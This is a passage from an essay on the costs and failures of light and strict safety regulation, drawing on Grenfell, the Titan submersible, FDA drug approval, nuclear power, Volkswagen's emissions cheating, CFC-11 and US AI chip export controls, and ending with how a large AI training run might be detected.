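Manufacturers paid laboratories to test their products and other bodies to certify them. The inquiry found that three manufacturers had abused this arrangement. Arconic, which made the panels, had tests showing that they burned much worse when folded into box shapes, as they were at Grenfell, than when riveted flat. It did not give those results to the British Board of Agrément, the body that certified the panels in Britain. (Arconic denies misleading anyone or selling an unsafe product.)

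Celotex, which made most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower, failed a large fire test early in 2014. It passed a second test that May with fire-resistant boards in critical parts of the test wall, then sold the product without mentioning the boards. Kingspan, which made a small amount of the tower's insulation, spent years using a single successful test from 2005 to sell its product for tall buildings of many designs, even though later tests of walls containing the product had gone disastrously.

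The testing and certifying bodies had commercial reasons not to ask difficult questions. The Building Research Establishment, which ran the Celotex tests, was a government laboratory until it was privatised in 1997, and then relied on fees. The inquiry found that it was complicit in the use of the extra boards. The British Board of Agrément also depended on income from the manufacturers whose products it certified, and the inquiry thought it too anxious to please them. A national body accredited both organisations, but the inquiry found that its assessments lacked rigour. The local council owned the tower, and its own inspectors approved the refurbishment.

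The government knew enough to act before the Grenfell fire. In 2001 it had commissioned a large fire test of panels with the same kind of plastic core, and they burned violently, but it did not publish the result. In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block, killed six people. The coroner asked ministers in 2013 to make the fire guidance clearer, but they had still not done so when Grenfell burned. The department responsible was under political pressure to cut the number of regulations. The inquiry concluded that this priority dominated the department's thinking so much that officials delayed or ignored even matters of life and death.

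Within two months of the Grenfell Tower fire, the government built walls like the tower's, set fire to them and published the results. This check had been missing before the disaster. Walls with the same type of panel as the tower failed even when the insulation behind the panels could not burn.

Since December 2018 the government has banned combustible materials from the outside walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres tall. The ban replaces a judgement about what is adequate with a prescriptive rule that is much harder to dispute. The Building Safety Act of 2022 also created a regulator that must approve the design of a tall residential building before construction starts. The inquiry recommended going further and bringing oversight of the industry under a single construction regulator. Ministers accepted its recommendations in February 2025, though some only in principle.

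### The Titan submersible

OceanGate, an American company, charged people to visit the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. In June 2023 the hull imploded on the way down, killing all five people aboard, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) called the deaths preventable. Investigators mainly blamed how the company designed, certified, maintained and inspected the craft. They also found, The Jerusalem Post reported, that Titan repeatedly descended to about 3,800 metres with a window rated for 650.

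American law requires the Coast Guard to inspect any submersible that carries even one paying passenger. OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists" and presented its dives as research. It launched its submersible, Titan, from a Canadian ship in international waters and never registered it in any country. It also chose not to use a classification society, a private body that checks vessels against engineering rules. In 2019 the company argued publicly that classification would slow innovation and could not prevent operator errors, which it said caused most accidents.

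That left OceanGate to set its own standard and check its own work. *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025) reported that people had repeatedly warned Rush that the craft was dangerous. In 2018 the company dismissed its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, after he objected to the state of the hull. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, which passed the complaint to the Coast Guard, but nobody stopped the project. According to Professional Mariner's *Titan report calls for stronger oversight of submersibles*, investigators listed an ineffective whistleblower process and inadequate rules for novel vessels among the causes.

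Another warning came in July 2022, when people aboard Titan heard a loud bang at the end of a dive, and sensors in the hull gave different readings afterwards. OceanGate did not work out what had happened and used the same hull the following year. An outside engineer with the power to keep Titan out of the water could have demanded proper testing before the first passenger dive and an inspection after the bang.

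Unlike Grenfell's residents, who had no say in how the panels performed in a fire test, Titan's passengers had signed waivers that mentioned death. Titan's main problem was therefore that customers who agreed to a dangerous dive had no way of knowing how dangerous it was.

The board made 17 recommendations. *Titan Tragedy Spurs Sweeping Safety Overhaul* (Schuler, 2025) describes them as an attempt to close loopholes and strengthen oversight of novel designs. The board's chair, Jason Neubauer, also wanted clear options for companies whose ideas do not fit the existing rules. This seems sensible, because a company with no practical way to get approval for a new design has more reason to work around the regulator.

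### Three different faults

The term "light regulation" obscures three separate faults in these cases. Sometimes no rule covers the danger. Sometimes there is a rule, but someone with an interest in the result checks whether the firm has followed it. And sometimes a good rule does not apply to the firm or place where the danger is.

| Fault | Example | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Boeing's representatives had no duty to report the ten-second simulator test | A duty to disclose it |
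| An interested party checks the rule | Cladding and insulation makers paid the bodies that tested and certified their products | Someone else choosing the test and paying for it |
| A gap in the rule's reach | OceanGate carried paying customers without a Coast Guard inspection | Rules that follow the operator into international waters |

Stricter rules would not have fixed all of these failures. A tougher fire standard would have done little good while manufacturers could add fire-resistant boards to the test wall. Doubling the Coast Guard's inspections of registered passenger submersibles would not have affected Titan, which was unregistered.

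The faults can also occur together. At Grenfell, the regulation was loosely worded, the guidance dealt mainly with the surface of a panel, and the testing was compromised. Fixing one fault may therefore leave the others in place. Even if the FAA had reviewed every document Boeing sent it about MCAS, it would not have seen the simulator result, because Boeing was not required to send it.

The obvious remedy for a conflict of interest is an independent checker, and researchers have run trials to measure how much difference independence makes. Independent checkers are harder to find when most of the expertise is inside the firm. The FAA could not have quickly replaced 1,500 company representatives with its own engineers. But it could have kept responsibility for reviewing the few documents about new software that could move the flight controls.

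### The disasters that did not happen

These cases have a weakness as evidence because governments hold inquiries after disasters, and nobody investigates a lightly regulated activity in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose 1,000 projects have light oversight and 100 have heavy oversight, and every project has a 1 per cent chance of disaster. We would expect ten disasters under light oversight and one under heavy oversight. Someone who read all eleven inquiry reports might conclude that light oversight was dangerous, even though the level of oversight made no difference to the risk.

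The House committee's own figures give some support to this objection. Deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in the twenty years before the Lion Air crash, and US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The FAA was delegating work throughout this period, and in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

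That record is impressive, but it counts only deaths on US airlines. It leaves out the 346 people who died on MAX aircraft flown by Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines, although the FAA had certified both aircraft. The record also reflects better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control, so it is hard to say what delegation contributed.

A more serious problem is that the committee examined only Boeing, not the other manufacturers to which the FAA had given similar powers. If their employees also felt pressured and kept quiet about bad tests, but their aircraft did not crash, the warning signs at Boeing would be less revealing than they look in hindsight. If the other companies were much more open, the fault may have been Boeing's management more than delegation itself. The panel that the FAA commissioned did find that Boeing had unusual freedom to approve its own certification plans,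 though the panel had not studied the other manufacturers exhaustively.

Light oversight also had some success with submersibles. Other builders of very deep-diving craft generally submitted them to classification societies, often when no law required it, and by most accounts the industry had gone decades without losing a passenger. Self-regulation worked for the companies that took part but could not compel the one that refused.

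The three inquiries can therefore show how oversight fails, but not how often. They are enough to refute some sweeping claims, such as that a large company's reputation will always make it careful, or that a certificate means someone independent has checked. We cannot judge from them whether another inspection would be worth its cost. That would require comparing similar activities under different kinds of oversight, including those where nothing went wrong. The alternating weeks at Boeing allowed a small comparison of this kind.

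Even that comparison would not help much for the rarest catastrophes. If a hundred firms like the one in the reference case operated for thirty years, there would be about a 74 per cent chance that none of them had a catastrophe, in which case light oversight would look like a success.

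## What does too much regulation cost?

Firms record what they spend on complying with a safety rule. Some rules also lead to deaths, which are harder to count.

Too much regulation can cause deaths by delaying useful products. Suppose a new drug would save 5,000 lives a year if it is safe, and a regulator holds it back for another year of tests. The tests have a 1 in 20 chance of finding a flaw that would have killed 20,000 people, so they save 1,000 lives on average. But the delay leads to 4,750 deaths on average, because there is a 19 in 20 chance that the drug is safe and 5,000 patients die waiting for it.

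A rule can also push people towards something more dangerous. American airlines let small children fly on a parent's lap, although a safety seat would protect them better. In 2005 the Federal Aviation Administration declined to require the seats, because some families would drive instead of paying for another ticket, and driving is much more dangerous than flying.

Rules can also protect established products from safer newcomers. If every new car design needs five years of tests and the cars already on the road need none, people will keep driving old cars with worse brakes. (Strict rules may also drive an activity out of inspectors' sight, and AI companies have kept some products out of heavily regulated markets.)

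### The 1962 drug law

Before 1962, an American company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. That year Congress began requiring proof of effectiveness, removed the deadline for the FDA's decision and gave the agency control over trials on people. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) asked whether the changes made patients better off.

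Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman modelled the number of new drugs to see whether something other than the law was responsible, using prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs companies had already developed. The model fitted the earlier years well, including a fall from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the law changed. For the years after the change, it predicted about 41 a year, roughly 25 more than companies introduced, and Peltzman blamed the law for the whole difference.

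That shortfall was probably a loss, because the drugs introduced just before the change seem to have been useful. Drugs introduced between 1960 and 1962 had an average market share of 8.3 per cent after one year and the same share after four. If exaggerated claims had been fooling doctors, they should have dropped the new drugs once they had some experience of them.

Peltzman also checked expert ratings from the American Medical Association. By his reading, 16 of 80 new drugs from 1960–62 were ineffective or poor value, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The apparent improvement rests on small numbers, and the market share of the 16 drugs was already falling by about 13 per cent a year without FDA intervention.

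| Effect of the 1962 law | Peltzman's estimate, per year |
|---|---|
| Benefits lost because of fewer new drugs | $300–400 million |
| Higher prices because of weaker competition | About $50 million |
| Money saved on ineffective drugs | At most $100–150 million, and probably less than half that |

Overall, he thought the law cost patients as much as a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their medicines. His evidence on competition was his weakest, and he doubted that the law worked as a disguised cartel for established companies.

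Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, describes the hostile reception these findings received in the Senate in 1973. FDA officials said that the number of truly important new drugs had been stable for 22 years. Peltzman later replied that their definition of "important" was subjective. Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly asked Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans were missing. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, answered that many of the missing drugs had never been developed. This is a fair answer, but the loss of drugs that never existed is very hard to check.

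A better objection is that Peltzman judged drugs by their sales. Doctors choose drugs they do not pay for, and a doctor who treats a few dozen people cannot easily tell whether a drug works. Steady sales may show only that doctors remained convinced. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a 2016 reply to Peltzman, adds that without a regulator to judge trials, cheap and poor ones would drive out expensive good ones, leaving doctors with even less evidence. New drugs also became rarer in several European countries in the 1960s, which suggests that the American law was not the only cause of the decline, though those countries had tightened their own rules too.

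William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain from 1962 to 1971 and found that Britain had gained more from getting effective drugs sooner than it had lost through side effects. His examples of drugs missing from the United States included practolol and oxprenolol, heart drugs that some people with asthma could tolerate better than the American alternative. The FDA approved no new heart and circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972. Agency staff told Seidman that one official, who thought there were already enough drugs on the market, had been able to block them.

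In 1974 the head of the FDA's drugs bureau retracted the agency's earlier denials that Americans were missing out on useful drugs. Wardell said the agency had improved markedly. Practolol turned out to be an awkward example of a drug Americans were missing, because its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s after they damaged some patients' eyes.

### Thalidomide

Thalidomide is the best-known case for strict regulation. Pregnant women in many countries took the sedative around 1960, and thousands of babies were born with missing or shortened limbs as a result. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept it off the American market because the company had not tested it adequately.

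Her decision did not protect everyone. The law let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for research with almost no supervision, and doctors did not have to tell patients that a drug was experimental. Seidman reports that about 20,000 Americans took thalidomide this way and that ten of their babies were born with deformities.

The thalidomide disaster helped to get the 1962 law passed, but it is poor evidence for the requirement that Peltzman criticised, proof of effectiveness. Kelsey had blocked thalidomide under the old law, which required only proof of safety. Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped the drug, since it was an effective sedative. The disaster supports the new controls on experimental use. One could keep those controls and the safety review while requiring less proof that a drug works.

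In separate work on safety, Peltzman weighed occasional drug disasters against delays to major advances. He suggested that Americans would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster access to new treatments. Seidman calls this analysis highly speculative because nobody knew how often such disasters or advances would occur.

An FDA lawyer told Seidman that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia. This was close to the truth, since in 2006 the FDA approved it for multiple myeloma, another cancer of the blood, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. Dying patients may reasonably accept a risk that would be absurd in a sleeping pill.

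### How sure should a regulator be?

Drug trials usually apply the same standard of proof to every disease. Companies design them so that a drug with no effect has only a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing to work. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which false-approval rate would do patients the least harm. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in an earlier version of the paper.

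1. Score the harm that each kind of mistake does to a patient, from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for death. Rejecting a drug that works leaves the patient with the disease, which scores 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. Approving a drug that does not work exposes the patient to side effects, which score 0.07 for every drug.
2. Multiply each score by the number of people with the disease.
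3. Add the harm done during the trial. Participants may suffer side effects from a useless drug, and each extra participant delays a useful one for everybody else.
4. Assume that half of the drugs entering trials work.
5. Find the trial size and pass mark that give the lowest expected harm.

The quantity to minimise, leaving out harm during the trial, is ½N(0.07α + sβ), where N is the number of patients, s is the severity of the disease, α is the chance of approving a useless drug and β is the chance of rejecting a useful one. In a trial of a given size, reducing α increases β.

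For pancreatic cancer, the best false-approval rate was 27.9 per cent, about eleven times the usual standard. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 per cent, so the usual standard is too loose for that disease. The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

To see why the first figure is so high, suppose that companies test 100 drugs for pancreatic cancer and that half of them work. Each trial has 1,027 patients taking the drug and 1,027 taking a placebo, the size Montazerhodjat and Lo recommend.

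| | 2.5% standard | 27.9% standard |
|---|---|---|
| Useless drugs approved | About 1 | About 14 |
| Useful drugs rejected | About 10 | About 1 |
| Harm from useless drugs (0.07 each) | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Harm from rejecting useful drugs (0.71 each) | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| Total harm score | 6.9 | 1.4 |

The looser standard approves about 13 more useless drugs, but also nine useful ones that the stricter standard would reject. Since losing a useful drug does ten times as much harm as approving a useless one, patients are much better off under the looser standard.

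The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern because they assume that half of pancreatic cancer drugs work. If 60 per cent worked, the best false-approval rate would rise to 51.2 per cent. Regulators can use evidence from earlier trials to improve on the assumption of half. In 2026 the FDA had draft guidance on combining such evidence with new results, and *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports the guidance's treatment of earlier evidence as pre-study information instead of subjective belief. But a looser standard might lower the proportion of drugs that work, because companies would have more reason to test drugs they did not expect to work.

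The severity scores are also averages. Most of the 3.7 million Americans with prostate cancer are not about to die of it, but a man with an advanced case may be about as willing to try an unproven drug as a patient with pancreatic cancer. A standard based on the average patient would be too strict for him.

Using one side-effect score for every drug looks like a more serious weakness, given what happened with thalidomide. For pancreatic cancer it matters surprisingly little. Suppose a useless drug killed everyone who took it, so that its score rose from 0.07 to 1. In a trial of the same size, the best false-approval rate would still be about 6 per cent. For a condition as slight as mild anaemia, which scores 0.005, the rate would fall to about 1 in 2,000. In both cases the calculation works because the harm has a limit: a drug cannot kill more people than take it. (Thalidomide stretches even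 this, since the worst harm fell on the patients' children.)

### Nuclear power

A reactor accident can harm people who never agreed to the risk, so the case for strict rules is stronger for reactors than for medicines. Excessive caution may also do great harm, because countries that do not build reactors often burn coal.

American reactors became more expensive as the industry gained experience. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) examined five decades of cost data and found that safety rules, which supporters of nuclear power often blame, were only part of the cause. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety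 rules explained only some of that rise. At recent plants, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

These categories may hide some of the effect of regulation. If a rule changes during construction, workers have to wait for new drawings and redo finished work, and the cost appears under labour and supervision. It would still be hard to blame regulators for most of the problem. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia received their licence in 2012, but the second did not enter service until 2024, and the project cost more than twice its original budget.

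Germany shut down almost half of its nuclear capacity after the 2011 Fukushima accident and closed its last reactors in 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate how the system would have operated if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Their 2019 working paper estimated that the phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and cost $12 billion a year in total. The 2022 published version lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

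Fukushima caused a little over $90 billion in damage, by the estimate given earlier. By a rough calculation that treats a euro as a dollar, Germany's phase-out would have been worthwhile if it prevented an accident of that size every 11 to 30 years. For accidents ten times worse, the phase-out would have had to prevent one every 110 to 300 years. Even the lower rate looks hard to defend, because the whole world has had very few severe accidents in several decades of running hundreds of reactors.

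Germany could still have ended nuclear power and avoided many of the deaths by closing its coal plants before its reactors.

The United States has moved to loosen its regulation of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, to decide on applications for new ones within 18 months. He also told it to reconsider its assumption that even a tiny dose of radiation does some harm, and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. In June 2025 he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson.

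Critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists argue that fixed deadlines and pressure from the White House threaten the commission's independence. Supporters can reply that slow licensing keeps out newer designs, some of which may be safer than existing reactors. A deadline at least forces the commission to consider the harm caused by delay. But a deadline saves little money if most of the expense comes from poor construction, and it could do harm if staff approve an application because time has run out.

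### When one mistake cannot be undone

The best reply to the arguments above is that the calculations for drugs and reactors depend on knowing roughly how bad a mistake could be, and for some activities we do not know. A government can also reverse a wrong refusal the next year, whereas a wrong approval may do permanent harm. People often defend this reasoning as a precautionary principle, but comparing the expected harm from each kind of mistake also supports it.

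The firm in the reference case produces $2 billion of value and $1 billion of expected harm a year, so on average society gains $1 billion. This assumes the estimated risk of 1 in 10,000 is correct. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the true risk is 1 in 1,000. Expected harm would then be $10 billion a year, and society would lose $8 billion. Averaged over both possibilities, society gains $100 million a year, so the activity is barely worth allowing.

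Now suppose a one-year study would reveal the true risk. The table gives the average gain over twenty years. It does not account for the cost of the study or people's preference for earlier benefits.

| Policy | Average gain over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Ban it permanently | $0 |
| Allow it permanently | $2 billion |
| Ban it during the study, then decide | $17.1 billion |
| Allow it during the study, then decide | $17.2 billion |

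If the government can withdraw its approval, it does slightly better by letting the firm operate during the study. But some approvals cannot be withdrawn, because other people have copied the technology or an organism has spread. The government then has to choose between $2 billion and $17.1 billion, and it should wait. So the reply holds when approval would be hard to reverse and we would learn something important by waiting. If the study would never settle the question, waiting amounts to a permanent ban, which in this example is worse than allowing the activity.

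The risk of irreversible harm is a weak objection to faster drug approval. Regulators can withdraw a drug after approving it, and they learn a great deal from the people who take it. Withdrawal cannot undo the harm to those people, but delaying approval also causes irreversible harm when patients die waiting for the drug.

The reply also fails if it lets us treat the possible loss as infinite, because any chance above zero would then outweigh any benefit. We would have to forbid vaccines, because we can imagine one that kills everybody twenty years later, but also forbid banning them, because the next pandemic might kill everybody first.

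A very large but finite loss avoids this problem. At the $10 million per life used in the reference case, the deaths of all 8 billion people alive today would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, not counting people who would have been born later. With a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, the expected harm would be $8 trillion a year, far more than the activity is worth. With a chance of 1 in 10 billion, it would be $8 million a year, which the firm's $2 billion of value would easily outweigh.

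The decision then depends on which estimate is closer to the truth. Someone who wants to ban the activity needs a reason to think the risk is closer to 1 in 10,000, such as a plausible way the disaster could happen or a previous near miss. The firm also needs a reason to think the risk is lower, because a clean record is weak evidence about a disaster this rare.

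## When do strict rules drive an activity out of sight?

A strict rule reduces harm only if firms obey it, and obeying usually costs more as the rule gets stricter. The economist Gary Becker once arrived late for a student's oral exam and had to choose between paying for a car park and leaving his car illegally on the street. Becker (1992), in *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, recalled weighing the likely fine against the price of the car park and choosing the street. (He did not get a ticket.)

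The theory he published in 1968, and again in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), is that people break a law when they expect to gain more that way than from anything else they could do with their time and money. Heyes (1998), in *Making Things Stick*, applies this to firms. A firm that cares only about its average profit will comply if

c ≤ πP

where c is the cost of complying, π is the chance that the regulator detects a breach, and P is the penalty.

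### A mild rule and a strict one

A stricter rule can do less good if firms find it cheaper to break than to follow. Suppose regulators detect 10 per cent of breaches and fine the firm $50 million each time. A firm then expects to lose $5 million by breaking a rule, so it will evade any rule that costs more than that to follow.

Suppose firms obey a safety rule only if obeying costs them less than $5 million. A mild rule costs every firm less than that and cuts the harm each one does by 60 per cent. All the firms obey, so total harm falls by 60 per cent. A strict rule would cut harm by 90 per cent at each firm that obeyed it, but the cost of obeying is spread evenly across firms from $2 million to $12 million. Only 30 per cent of firms obey, so total harm falls by 27 per cent.

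| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Firms obeying the strict rule | Fall in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 million | 30% | 27% |
| 15% | $7.5 million | 55% | 50% |
| 20% | $10 million | 80% | 72% |
| 25% | $12.5 million | All | 90% |

The strict rule works better than the mild one once regulators detect a little over 17 per cent of breaches, assuming that firms that evade the strict rule carry on exactly as before. But hiding might make those firms more dangerous, for example because they can no longer call in outside engineers. If hiding made each of them 39 per cent more harmful, the strict rule would achieve nothing at a 10 per cent chance of detection.

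The government could raise the fine instead. Becker points out that this is cheaper, because catching people requires police and courts, while a fine only transfers money. At a 10 per cent chance of detection, a $120 million fine would make every firm in the example obey.

But, as with damages, a firm cannot pay a fine larger than its assets. If each firm had assets of $60 million, regulators would have to detect 20 per cent of breaches to make them all comply, however large the official fine. The same limit applies to the firm in the reference case. If it had been keeping the whole $2 billion a year that its activity is worth, and the government banned that activity, the threat of losing its $20 billion in assets would deter it only if the yearly chance of detection were at least 10 per cent.

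The evidence is mixed on whether fines or detection do more to improve compliance. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one more fine raised compliance with pollution rules substantially more than one more inspection. But an extra fine is different from a larger one, because it may also convince other firms that the regulator is serious. *Certainty of Punishment* cites crime statistics in which the chance of punishment matters more than its severity, and experiments that found the opposite.

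The example also assumes the same fine for every breach, large or small. W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser made that assumption when they advised under-resourced regulators to choose milder standards in most circumstances. In *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, Jones (1989) showed that this advice depends on how the penalty varies with the size of the breach.

Suppose a factory emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant. Cutting x tonnes costs it x² thousand dollars, and exceeding the limit by y tonnes brings an expected fine of y² thousand dollars. The factory's cheapest choice is to emit 80 tonnes if the limit is 60, and 60 tonnes if the limit is 20. It breaks both limits, but it pollutes less under the stricter one.

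Firms comply more often than the formula predicts. Heyes reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often did not pursue the violations it found, and that expected fines were small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms complied much of the time. Managers may overestimate the risk or worry about the company's reputation. Badrinath and Bolster, whom Heyes cites, estimated that damage to reputation made up 86 per cent of the penalty for an environmental prosecution. Concern for reputation does little to deter a breach that managers expect to keep hidden, because customers cannot punish a company for one they do not know about.

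### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that cheated on emissions tests, according to the Justice Department. In the laboratory, the cars met the limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, but the EPA found that they emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road. The company pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017, including obstruction of justice.

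The cars passed their laboratory tests, so more of those tests would not have helped. The fraud emerged after researchers at West Virginia University drove two Volkswagens on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The chance of detection therefore depends on what inspectors measure as well as how often they visit.

The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* gives the criminal and civil penalties. The company had already agreed to a settlement of up to $14.7 billion, much of it to buy back cars and compensate their owners. Together, the penalties and settlement come to about $32,000 a car. If cheating saved $1,000 a car, to take an illustrative figure, it would have been worthwhile only with a chance of detection below about 3 per cent. Volkswagen's managers may have thought the risk was that small, expected a much lighter penalty, or never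 calculated it.

Volkswagen cheated partly because the American limit was strict. Volkswagen admitted in its plea agreement that staff had realised they could not design a diesel that met the limit and still attracted enough buyers. But the company also put cheating software in millions of cars in Europe, where the limit was looser. The West Virginia team also tested a BMW, which mostly met the American limit on the road, so it was possible to build a diesel that complied without cheating.

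From 2017 the European Union tested new car models on the road as well as in the laboratory. At first it let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit during the road test. This limit was looser, but the road test was much harder to cheat.

### A banned gas

CFC-11 is a gas that factories once used to make insulating foam. It destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light, so governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to stop producing it by 2010. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

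In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that atmospheric CFC-11, measured at remote stations around the world, had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, but those leaks could not easily explain a sudden change, so the researchers suspected that somebody was making it again.

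A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The source of the rest is uncertain because many other parts of the world have no such stations. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in 2018 that Chinese foam makers had told its investigators they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal substitute.

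The monitoring worked slowly. The first paper appeared about five years after emissions rose, and the stations could be used to trace emissions to a region but not to a factory. An individual producer may have run little risk until China's government began inspecting foam makers and closing illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their level before the rise.

### American controls on AI chips

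American controls on AI chips are security rules meant to keep advanced computing power from China's armed forces and AI developers, not safety standards for AI systems. They are still a useful test case for safety regulation, because a government that wanted to limit dangerous AI training would have to keep track of the same chips.

The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

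The Justice Department revealed a smuggling case on the day Trump announced the H200 decision, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026). In March 2026, prosecutors brought a bigger case against a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two other people linked to the company. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the three allegedly diverted at least $510 million worth of servers to China and deceived auditors. Prosecutors did not charge the company, which said the alleged conduct broke its policies.

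*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that eleven people had been charged in four cases and that two of them had pleaded guilty. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports five prosecutions by 1 December. Apart from the guilty pleas, no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Prosecutions are also a poor measure of total smuggling, because they cover only the schemes that investigators found. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. That range is too wide to show what share the authorities catch.

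Nvidia argues that smuggling its chips is not worthwhile. According to *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025), a company spokesman said that data centres are too complex to build easily from smuggled chips and that Nvidia would not support or repair them. Going without that support would make evasion more expensive even if nobody were caught. But Nvidia has an interest in making this argument, and if the indictments are right, some buyers thought the chips were worth having anyway.

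Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centres in other countries, which put the activity beyond the rule's reach without necessarily breaking it. The Commerce Department tried to close this gap on 16 November 2026 with a new rule, described in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre in any country if it will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips provide. They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

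The department also withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader set of controls from January 2025, which it said "has never been enforced". The rule looked strict but gave no one a reason to comply.

A week later the department added Megaspeed, a Singapore computing company, and six other firms to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. In the listing, the department cited a significant risk of diversion but did not say that any had happened, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

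American authorities opened their investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). A former official quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* doubted that the blacklisting would make much difference, because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's processors. But according to the article, other American controls already cover the most advanced chips wherever they are made.

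### Could a company hide a large training run?

Strict rules are harder to evade when an activity depends on a few suppliers, leaves traces that outsiders can see, and has a lawful alternative that most firms would accept.

| Activity | Few suppliers? | Visible traces? | Lawful alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling dirty diesel cars | Yes | Only on the road | Cleaner cars, at a higher cost |
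| Making CFC-11 | No | Yes, in the atmosphere | Other gases, at a higher cost |
| Smuggling AI chips | Yes, until somebody resells them | Few | Weaker chips, or a licence |
| Large AI training runs | Yes | Power use and buildings | Depends on the rule |

Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the vast majority of them. A regulator could therefore count the chips at the factory, but tracking them afterwards is harder, as the smuggling cases suggest. In November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips were.

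The largest training runs are also hard to hide because of their size. California's law on advanced AI applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. About 25,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed would need nearly four months to do that many operations, and 750 chips at the same speed would need more than ten years. Not counting cooling, the 25,000 chips would draw about 17.5 megawatts, as much as 15,000 American homes.

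A power bill shows that a data centre is busy but not what it is computing, since the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed checking by having chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory. The developer would keep records that let an inspector confirm which training run had produced the snapshot. Governments would also monitor chip sales so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock.

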